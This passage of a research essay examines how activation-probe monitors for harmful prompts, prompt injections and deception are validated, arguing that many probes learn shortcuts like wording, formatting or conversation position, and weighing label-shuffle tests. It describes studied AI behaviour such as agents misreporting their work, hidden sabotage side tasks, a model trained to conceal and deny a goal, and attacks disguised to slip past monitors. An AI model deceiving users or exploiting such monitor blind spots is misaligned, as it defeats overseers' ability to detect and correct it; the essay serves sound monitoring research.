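| Safe prompts with alarming words | Benign | 20–60% | False alarms |

The probes would easily have passed a global shuffle test, because an accuracy of 98% on 100 malicious and 100 benign test prompts is more than 13 standard deviations above chance.

Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers that only count words, or sequences of two or three words. These classifiers were 84–100% accurate on held-out prompts from the training datasets, and mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer of three of the models, where the model has barely processed the text, were 94–98% accurate. A probe could therefore do very well on these datasets by detecting vocabulary. This doesn't prove that the probes did so, since two classifiers can have the same accuracy for different reasons.

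Wang and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts while keeping their grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified most of these cleaned prompts as malicious. The lowest accuracy was 8%, which means that the probe raised a false alarm on 92% of them. The paper is confusing about which label counted as correct. The researchers predict in one passage that a probe that detected harm would do worse on cleaned prompts, but they later write that the probes mistook benign content for malicious, which makes sense only if "benign" was the correct answer.

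GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts, and the false alarms mostly disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instructional patterns, meaning typical ways of phrasing a malicious request. They also found that the probes depended on trigger words, since the probes flagged 40–80% of safe prompts such as "How to kill a Python process".

### What the cleaned prompts leave open

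These results show that the probes relied heavily on a prompt's wording, but not that the activations lack information about harm. In the training data, malicious wording and harmful content always occurred together, so a probe could fit the labels equally well using either one. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether the original prompts were harmful, the models were right 96.5–100% of the time. It's unclear how the models would have classified the cleaned prompts.

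The cleaned prompts were also unlike anything in the training data. GPT-4o had instructions to replace harmful words with harmless ones that look or sound similar, and the example given was changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes". A language model may well treat that as a misspelled request to launder money. The probe would then raise a false alarm because the model misinterpreted the prompt.

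The paraphrase results are also ambiguous because the probes may classify almost any unfamiliar wording as benign. They classified most of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench as benign. Such a probe would get the paraphrased prompts right without detecting that they are harmless. Paraphrasing the harmful originals too would test for this. If the probe missed those as well, its recovery on the harmless ones would be weak evidence that it detects harmlessness.

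The collapse on new datasets may be partly an effect of narrow training, since each probe was trained on only one malicious dataset. Of the two malicious datasets used in these tests, ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while AdvBench consists mostly of commands, as does the benign dataset Alpaca. A probe that learned to tell questions from commands would miss AdvBench almost completely, as these probes did. The accuracies also depend on a fixed threshold, so they don't measure how well the probes ranked new malicious prompts against benign ones. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, probes trained on many datasets at once had much smaller losses in AUROC.

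A researcher could answer most of these questions by adding cleaned prompts to the training data as benign examples and testing the new probe on other pairs. If the new probe succeeded, the activations must already have contained the information about harm.

### Clean twins and look-alikes

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on prompt injections. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates four applications, including a bank and an office workspace. An AI agent uses software tools to complete a task, and in some runs a tool's output contains an attacker's instructions. Researchers usually train a probe by comparing the moments just after the agent has read an injection with the other moments in the same runs.

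Those moments also differ in timing and in how much text the agent has just read. Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on seven numbers that describe the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. It used no activations, but its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, close to the 0.97 to 1.00 of standard probes.

They then built matched counterfactuals, which are copies of an example that keep as much as possible the same and change the property the probe is meant to detect. An attack's clean twin is the same moment in a run without the injection. Its look-alike has the attack's formatting around a harmless notice. They also inserted harmless instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The table shows the median share that probes flagged across six models, in the applications they were trained on:

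| Test case | Standard probe | New classifier, standard data | New classifier, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack without formatting | 98% | 97% | 96% |
| Clean twin | 80% | 59% | 17% |
| Look-alike | 98% | 95% | 11% |
| Harmless instruction | 90% | 81% | 33% |

The matched data included clean twins and look-alikes as negative examples. The last two columns use the same classifier, so the difference between them comes from the data. The activations contained information about the injection itself, and the probe used it once the shortcuts stopped working. The standard probe had also learned some of this information, since it had an AUROC of 0.87 for attacks against their clean twins.

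Each counterfactual mostly removes the shortcut it was built for. Adding only clean twins reduced false alarms on twins from 57% to 22%, but the probe still flagged 89% of look-alikes. Adding only look-alikes showed the reverse pattern. When Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into attack formats that had no look-alikes in training, the improved probe flagged 49% of them.

*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026), an earlier study of an agent that uses web pages, found a more extreme case. Four numbers about the step and the prompt's length gave an AUROC of 1.000 for injections in web pages and in tool outputs. When the researchers compared each attack with benign text inserted in the same run, the probe's AUROC was about 0.36 for both kinds of injection, so it usually ranked the benign text higher. The benign texts weren't exactly the same length as the attacks, which may partly explain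 this result.

### Sarcasm, rehearsals and medieval peasants

For deception probes, the obvious matched cases are false statements that nobody intends as deception. *Position* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tested several such cases on two probes for Llama-3.3-70B that Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published in 2025. One probe was trained on facts that followed an instruction to be honest or deceptive, and the other on role-play in which a character has a reason to lie.

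Both probes flagged 87–100% of the answers when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of "wrong answers only", answering counterfactual prompts or rehearsing an actor's line. In one rehearsal, the model only had to recite "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week". The probes flagged fewer than 36% of answers when the model paraphrased or translated a deceptive line, or spoke as an alien. When the model played a medieval peasant, the role-play probe flagged 96% of answers and the other flagged 4%.

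Gupta and colleagues conclude that these probes don't detect an intent to deceive and may react to role-play, false statements or the topic of deception. They limit the conclusion to these two probes. All the test answers were labeled "honest", so the tests can't show whether real lies would have scored even higher. The low rate for the alien is also weak evidence, because an alien's answer can be true, as in the paper's example, where the alien correctly names Russia as the largest country.

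von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier truth, lie and deception probes on role-play, one of them also in a version adapted to chat. They collected 8,916 answers from three models. Each model answered questions truthfully as a helpful assistant and falsely as one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther or a Ptolemaic astronomer.

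In these data the system prompt, which tells the model whom to play, predicts the label perfectly. The researchers therefore also placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt, which makes a matched pair. Here are the AUROCs for some of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B:

| What the probe was trained on | Answers after their own prompts | Both answers after the character's prompt | Compliance test |
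|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after an honest or dishonest instruction | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-play with a reason to lie | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| True and false facts in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus orders to answer wrongly (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

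One question in the compliance test is 7 + 6, with the answer to be given in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the false one, "[11]", follows it. An AUROC of 0.032 means the probe rated the false but obedient answer as more truthful in about 97% of comparisons. A probe that depends on obedience in this way would score very well on any dataset in which the honest answers are also the obedient ones, and a global shuffle on that dataset would confirm that its score wasn't luck.

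The new probe's perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising because its training data included true answers that disobey an order. Its score of 0.976 on the characters is more impressive, since it had trained on none of them. But passing tests for known confounders doesn't rule out other confounders. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on compliance and two similar tests, but its AUROC was only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

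The two studies also differ on what a deception probe should detect. Gupta and colleagues treat a medieval peasant who talks about evil spirits as honest, so they count flagging the answer as a false alarm. von Klinski and colleagues count any statement that contradicts the assistant's normal beliefs as a lie, because it may mislead a user whatever the reason for it. By their definition, the role-play probe correctly flagged most of the peasant's answers. No statistical test can settle this, so the developer has to decide which answers the probe should flag before anyone can say that it reads the wrong thing.

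### One word for many kinds of deception

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that deception isn't a single property. They studied probes trained on instruction pairs. In the standard pair, the model pretends to be either an honest or a deceptive person and then begins the same factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the...". Only the instruction differs between the two classes.

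The researchers trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instruction pairs, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the facts. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instruction pair explained 71.0%. The choice of instruction clearly matters a great deal, although these shares depend on how widely each factor was varied. The researchers wrote dozens of instruction pairs but tried only three layers on Gemma.

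Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect kinds of deceptive intent. The result is equally consistent with probes that detect traces of the instruction's wording, because changing the instruction changes both the intent and the wording.

The standard probe's AUROC ranged from 0.984 on a dataset where the model is told to lie to 0.374 on part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. But probes trained on each dataset separately reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. All nine would presumably pass a global shuffle, but that test doesn't measure whether any of them would work on the other datasets.

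Averaged over the ten datasets, the standard probe had an AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset gave 0.797. The 0.797 is too optimistic because the researchers chose the probes by their scores on the test data. When they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested on the other half, that probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Specialised probes therefore still seem to help.

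### Which check would have caught each failure?

The table below separates what the researchers reported from what follows from the way they built their data:

| Failure | Shuffle within groups | Classifier without activations | Matched counterfactuals | New sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts, Wang and colleagues | Inferred: impossible, each dataset has one class | Reported: accuracy of 0.84–1.00 | Reported: 63–92% of cleaned prompts flagged | Reported: most new attacks missed |
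| Prompt injections, Kale and Vishwanath | Inferred: shuffling within each step exposes position but not length | Reported: AUROC of 0.91–0.98 | Reported: 80% of clean twins flagged | Reported: high scores in new applications too |
| Sarcasm and recitals, Gupta and colleagues | Inferred: impossible for the instruction probe, each instruction has one class | Inferred: the instruction gives away the training label | Reported: 87–100% flagged | Reported: AUROCs above 0.96 in some earlier tests |
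| Role-play, von Klinski and colleagues | Inferred: impossible, each system prompt has one class | Reported: the system prompt predicts every label | Reported: AUROC as low as 0.33 | Reported: 0.86–0.94 for most probes |
| Pressure to lie, Natarajan and colleagues | Inferred: impossible, each instruction has one class | Inferred: the instruction gives away the training label | Not reported | Reported: AUROC of 0.374 |

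A restricted shuffle would rarely have produced a useful p-value, because in most of these datasets no group contains both classes. It would still have been worth trying, because the researcher would have noticed this flaw.

Testing a probe on data from a new source exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working there. New sources exposed the failures on malicious prompts and on MASK, but they missed the one on injections, because AgentDojo inserts injections in much the same way in all four applications. In the role-play data, too, most probes looked good until the researchers put both answers after the same prompt. Matched counterfactuals caught every failure on which researchers tried them, but they first had to suspect the shortcut.

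### When a correlate is good enough

An operator may not care why a monitor works. If nearly all attacks on a product have a certain format and almost no ordinary text does, a probe that detects the format will catch attacks. David and Fomin take this practical view, claiming only that their probe ranks malicious prompts from new datasets better, not that it detects harmfulness itself. The added instruction that helped most for Llama was to classify the message as "malicious" or "benign", but asking for "A" or "B" without explaining the letters helped almost as much. Natarajan and colleagues likewise recommend building a probe for the kind of deception an organisation fears most, and Hollinsworth and colleagues trained on very varied falsehoods and tested on difficult new tasks.

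Kale and Vishwanath's results partly support this reply. In the training applications, with a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary tool outputs, the standard probe caught 79% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. The new classifier caught 91% when trained on the standard data and 95% when trained on matched data, so most of the gain came from the classifier. In new applications, with the threshold set on each application's ordinary traffic, the standard probe caught 87%, compared with 74% for the probe trained on matched data. Most clean twins score below such a strict threshold, so the shortcut does little harm at that setting.

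However, the correlate has to stay stable. Suppose 1% of a million tool outputs are attacks, and a probe detects a format that occurs in 95% of attacks and 1% of harmless outputs. It flags 9,500 attacks and 9,900 harmless outputs, so about half of its flags are correct. If a software update puts the same format into 10% of harmless outputs, the probe flags 99,000 of those, and only 9% of its flags are correct. If attackers stop using the format, the probe misses their attacks. Nobody could have predicted either change from the probe's original p-value.

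An operator who relies on a correlate therefore needs evidence that it holds where the monitor will run, and has to keep checking that it still does. A benchmark can't provide that evidence. Kale and Vishwanath point out that the position and length cues come from how AgentDojo is built, and that real traffic may not share them.

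## What would the test add to today's deception and harmful-intent monitors?

Jalal-Kamali, Kong and Li, and others have shuffled labels to study what language models represent, but researchers who build monitors seem to do this less. McKenzie and colleagues, Kramár and colleagues, and Hollinsworth and colleagues don't describe a shuffled-label control in the main text of their papers, and neither do two smaller studies. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested probes on AI agents that misreport their own work. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2026) trained probes on as few as one positive example.

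The table starts with the study where a permutation test would add least:

| Study | Positive examples | What the researchers searched | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | About 3,200 for testing | Layers, six probe types | Language models, word frequencies | Recall of 43% at 1% false positives, against 55% for the best language model |
| Kramár and colleagues | 1,969 for training, hundreds or more of each attack type for testing | One layer, 100 random seeds per probe type, about 2,500 computer-written designs | Gemini models given a prompt | Weighted error of 2.6%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
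| Hollinsworth and colleagues | About 76,500 for training, 350 sabotage episodes per agent for testing | Six fixed layers, 16 or 32 training settings per probe type, three follow-up questions | Text monitors, the agent's own answer | AUROC of 0.987, against 0.977 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 37 for testing | One layer | No other detector | AUROC of 0.979, recall of 18.9% at 1% false positives |
| Tyagi and Heimersheim | 1 to 10 for training | One layer per model, 13 probe types | The same probes trained on balanced data | AUROC about 0.05 higher with many extra negatives |

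### Large test sets

McKenzie and colleagues chose their probe's layer by cross-validation on the training data, so that choice can't have inflated the test scores. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.916 over six test sets. The AUROC of a probe that guesses at random would have a standard deviation of 0.063 on the smallest set (43 positives and 43 negatives) and 0.011 on the largest (2,984 examples). A score near 0.9 is more than six standard deviations above chance even on the smallest set, so a p-value would add almost nothing.

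Their comparison with a classifier based on word frequencies is more informative. The probe did far better, so its ratings didn't depend on vocabulary alone. But a single word could still cause a wrong rating. The probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes until the researchers removed the word "emergency".

Kramár and colleagues searched much more widely. They trained each type of probe from 100 random seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation error. They also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 designs. They believe that a large early improvement came from lucky seeds, and the winning designs improved less on the test data than the validation scores suggested. Since the test data played no part in the selection, it would be enough to shuffle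 the test labels for the finished probe, without repeating the search after every shuffle.

The test set is also less varied than its size suggests, because its 17,108 jailbreak prompts were made by applying known tricks to the same set of at most 918 short prompts. A correct shuffle would keep all versions of a prompt together.

A permutation test could still show that the simplest probe fails on very long prompts. The probe caught 0.9% of the attacks hidden in them and flagged 0.5% of long harmless prompts, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. A single p-value for all the test data would hide this failure, because the same probe caught 86% of short attacks.

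Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 scenarios from a benchmark called SHADE-Arena, each with 25 episodes that include a hidden side task and 25 that don't. A researcher could take the probe's highest score in each episode and shuffle the labels among a scenario's 50 episodes, which allows about 10¹⁴ labelings per scenario. However, only the episodes with a side task contain an instruction to do it, so a probe that detected this instruction would also pass the test. The study guards against that better by also counting the steps before the agent starts the side task as negatives, since the agent has already received the instruction by then.

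### Is the probe better than its rival?

A probe with an AUROC of 0.987 is clearly better than chance, but it may not be better than a text monitor with an AUROC of 0.977. Shuffling labels tests only whether the probe is better than chance. To compare the two monitors, a researcher could calculate both AUROCs in each of the 14 scenarios and randomly swap them within scenarios. If the monitors were equally good, each of the 2¹⁴ = 16,384 patterns of swaps would be equally likely.

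Choices made on the test data matter much more in such a comparison. After each step, Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the agent a follow-up question and scored the activations on a "yes" and a "no" answer, a method they took from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' 2025 deception probes. They tried three questions and chose a different one for each of their two benchmarks. On BashArena, the second benchmark, the chosen question raised every probe's AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 for two of the three agents. The best probe on that benchmark led the strongest text monitor by only 0.004 (0.980 against 0.976). Choosing among three questions could easily affect a lead that small, though it can't explain an AUROC of 0.98.

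David and Fomin used tests of this kind to see whether an added instruction improves a probe. Their nine datasets with attacks allow 2⁹ = 512 patterns of gains and losses, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value was 2/512, or 0.004. They relied more on a count across three language models, in which the instruction helped in 22 of 27 cases (p < 0.001). But the three models share the same nine datasets, so the 27 cases aren't independent and the p-value overstates the strength of the evidence.

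### Thirty-seven false reports

In AgentDecept, agents carry out everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as email and shopping, under pressures such as a corrupted file or a message that claims to come from someone in authority. A language model then compares what the agent told the user with the record of what it did. Zhang and colleagues replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on that model's activations to detect false claims, omissions and evasive wording.

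The test set for the false-claims probe had 37 runs with false claims and 295 without. At that size, the AUROC of a probe with no signal has a standard deviation of 0.050, so the actual AUROC of 0.979 is more than nine standard deviations above chance. This probe too would easily pass an ordinary permutation test, so running one would add little.

A control task could be more revealing. The 477 tasks in the benchmark are variants of 257 originals, and the main text doesn't describe how the researchers divided the runs between training and testing. If variants of one task were in both sets, the probe could have scored higher by recognising the task. The control task would assign one random label to each original task, and an average AUROC clearly above 0.5 on the test runs would expose the overlap.

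There is far less evidence about omissions and evasive wording, which add only two positive runs to the 37 for false claims. With two positives, a worthless probe would have an AUROC above 0.84 about 5% of the time. Combining the three probes also made detection worse. At a 2% false positive rate, the combined detector caught 14 of the 39 runs, while the probe for false claims alone caught 21 of its 37.

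### Training on one to ten positives

Developers may have very few confirmed cases of the behavior that worries them most. Tyagi and Heimersheim simulated this with spam emails and with dishonest answers from MASK. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or many more (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). For the five best probe types, the extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain almost disappeared.

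The Gemma and Llama experiments were repeated with 10 random seeds, which changed the examples used for training and testing but not the labels. This measures how much the results depend on the choice of examples, but not how well a probe would score if it learned nothing from its few positive examples.

A permutation test can measure that. Suppose the training data contain one dishonest answer and 340 honest ones. The researcher labels each of the 341 answers in turn as the only dishonest one, refits the probe and scores it on the real test labels. If the true labeling gives the highest score, p = 1/341, or about 0.003. The probe has then learned something from the dishonest answer that it would be unlikely to learn from a randomly chosen honest one. As in the medical study by Mishra and colleagues, keeping the real test labels spreads out the scores from the shuffled training labels, so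 a good probe may fail the test, but passing it is convincing evidence.

Tyagi and Heimersheim only simulated a shortage of positives, so they had plenty for testing their probes. A developer with ten real incidents might train on five and test on the other five, along with 1,000 harmless examples. A worthless probe's AUROC would then have a standard deviation of 0.13. If the developer tried 13 types of probe and all were worthless, the best AUROC would average about 0.72, assuming independent scores. Trying all 13 at each of 80 layers would raise that average to about 0.88. Correlated scores would lower both figures, but to measure by how much, the developer would have to repeat the search on each shuffle.

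The test would add the most here. Tyagi and Heimersheim mostly avoided the problem by fixing the layer and training settings in advance, partly because someone with so few positive examples can't set any aside for validation. They plan to compare layers in future work, which would make the test more valuable.

### Significant but not useful

Suppose a developer sets a monitor's threshold on separate data so that 1% of harmless examples exceed it, then tests the monitor on 20 new positives. If the monitor is worthless, each positive has a 1% chance of exceeding the threshold. The probability of two or more hits is

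1 − 0.99²⁰ − 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹ = 0.017

Two hits are therefore significant at the 5% level, but the monitor has missed 18 of the 20 positives.

One of Kramár and colleagues' attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, caught 12% of the attacks in long prompts and flagged none of the long harmless prompts. A permutation test on those prompts would give a tiny p-value for this probe, even though it missed 88% of the attacks.

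In AgentDecept, the probe for false claims caught only 7 of the 37 runs at a 1% false positive rate, despite its AUROC of 0.979. That rate is per turn, and runs in this benchmark average 16 turns. If false alarms were independent across turns, about 15% of honest runs would have at least one (1 − 0.99¹⁶). Flagging 15% of runs at random would catch five or six of the 37, so catching seven would be little better than chance.

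The AUROC rules this out. Thirty of the deceptive runs scored below the threshold, so any honest run above it outranks at least those 30. If a share s of honest runs is above the threshold, AUROC can be at most 1 − (30/37)s. An AUROC of 0.979 therefore limits s to 2.6%, or 7 of the 295 honest runs. The probe caught seven of the 37 deceptive runs, far more than chance would produce at that rate, but a user would still receive the other 30 false reports without a warning. Recall depends heavily on the threshold, rising to 57% at 2% false positives and 100% at 5%.

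A probe can even have a good AUROC and be no better than chance at its threshold. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers towards a fictional company and to deny having this goal. With users on a free plan, the model behaved normally. Its denials to those users gave the probe an AUROC of 0.75 but a recall of only 2% at 2% false positives, exactly what random flags would achieve. With 50 examples of each class, 0.75 would be four standard deviations above chance. (The researchers suggest that in this role the model may not believe it has the goal, in which case the probe is right not to flag the denials.)

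The p-value from the test set also doesn't depend on how common harmful requests are in actual use. If only one request in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will flag about 111 harmless requests for every harmful one, so fewer than 1% of its flags will be right.

For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. To show that a monitor's rate is that low, the developer would need about 33,000 harmless examples with no false alarms, because zero false alarms on N examples implies, with 95% confidence, a true rate below 3/N. Kramár and colleagues had about enough short harmless prompts (33,132), but their selected probe flagged 0.7% of them, or roughly 230.

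### The case for requiring the test

The test is quick to run on a finished probe, since shuffling its test labels takes seconds, and on ridge regression, which has a shortcut. That is one argument for requiring the test, but it is weaker for the probes that developers now prefer. McKenzie and colleagues report that training took up to two hours on one graphics processor, and at that rate 200 refits could take 400 hours.

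But checking for leaks takes far fewer shuffles than calculating a p-value. With 1,500 positives and 1,500 negatives in the test set, each AUROC from shuffled labels has a standard deviation of about 0.01. The average of five shuffles is accurate to about 0.005, so a leak that raised that average to 0.55 would be obvious.

Supporters can also point out that the test exposes faulty pipelines, and data leaks occur even in serious work. Kramár and colleagues made 2,147 long attack prompts by inserting short attacks into computer code, then found that 1,711 of them matched attacks in the training data and excluded all of these from the evaluation. They found the overlap by comparing the prompts, which is simpler than shuffling and identifies the affected examples. Shuffling would have revealed the overlap only if matching prompts had kept the same label, and to ensure that, the researchers would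 already have needed to know which prompts matched. Shuffling is better at catching errors that nobody thought to look for, such as selecting activations before splitting the data.

The test also accounts for luck in the search for a good probe, as long as the researcher repeats the search after every shuffle. A separate test set does this more simply, so the argument for the shuffle test is strongest for developers with too few positive examples to set any aside.

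### The case against

The main results of all the larger studies here would pass the test. Critics can argue that nearly every other monitor would too, and that a requirement wastes effort if it never changes a decision. But a probe can pass on the whole test set and fail on part of it, as the simplest Gemini probe probably would on long prompts. Probes in small studies can also fail outright, as one did in the EEG study.

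A more serious worry is that someone who reads "deception monitor, p = 0.001" may conclude that the monitor detects deception, although the probes that flagged "How to make a bread" would have had equally small p-values. A high AUROC can mislead in the same way, so this is partly a reason to report every score more carefully. A developer can state the null hypothesis next to the p-value and give the recall at the threshold that the monitor will use. That helps careful readers, but some drug chemists came to run the test by rote even though they had clear guidance on what it means.

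The requirement could also displace harder tests, including two that found weaknesses shuffling would not have revealed. Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as parts of a story, and their selected probe missed 42% of them. McKenzie and colleagues wrote about 100 difficult prompts by hand and found that phrases such as "responsible money laundering" could cause their probe to make errors.

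Running a few shuffles mostly takes computer time, while writing good attacks and matched examples takes people who understand the subject, so one needn't take resources from the other. But whoever approves the monitor has limited attention to divide between them. If a developer can meet the requirement with a p-value alone, they are under less pressure to pay for tests that the monitor might fail.
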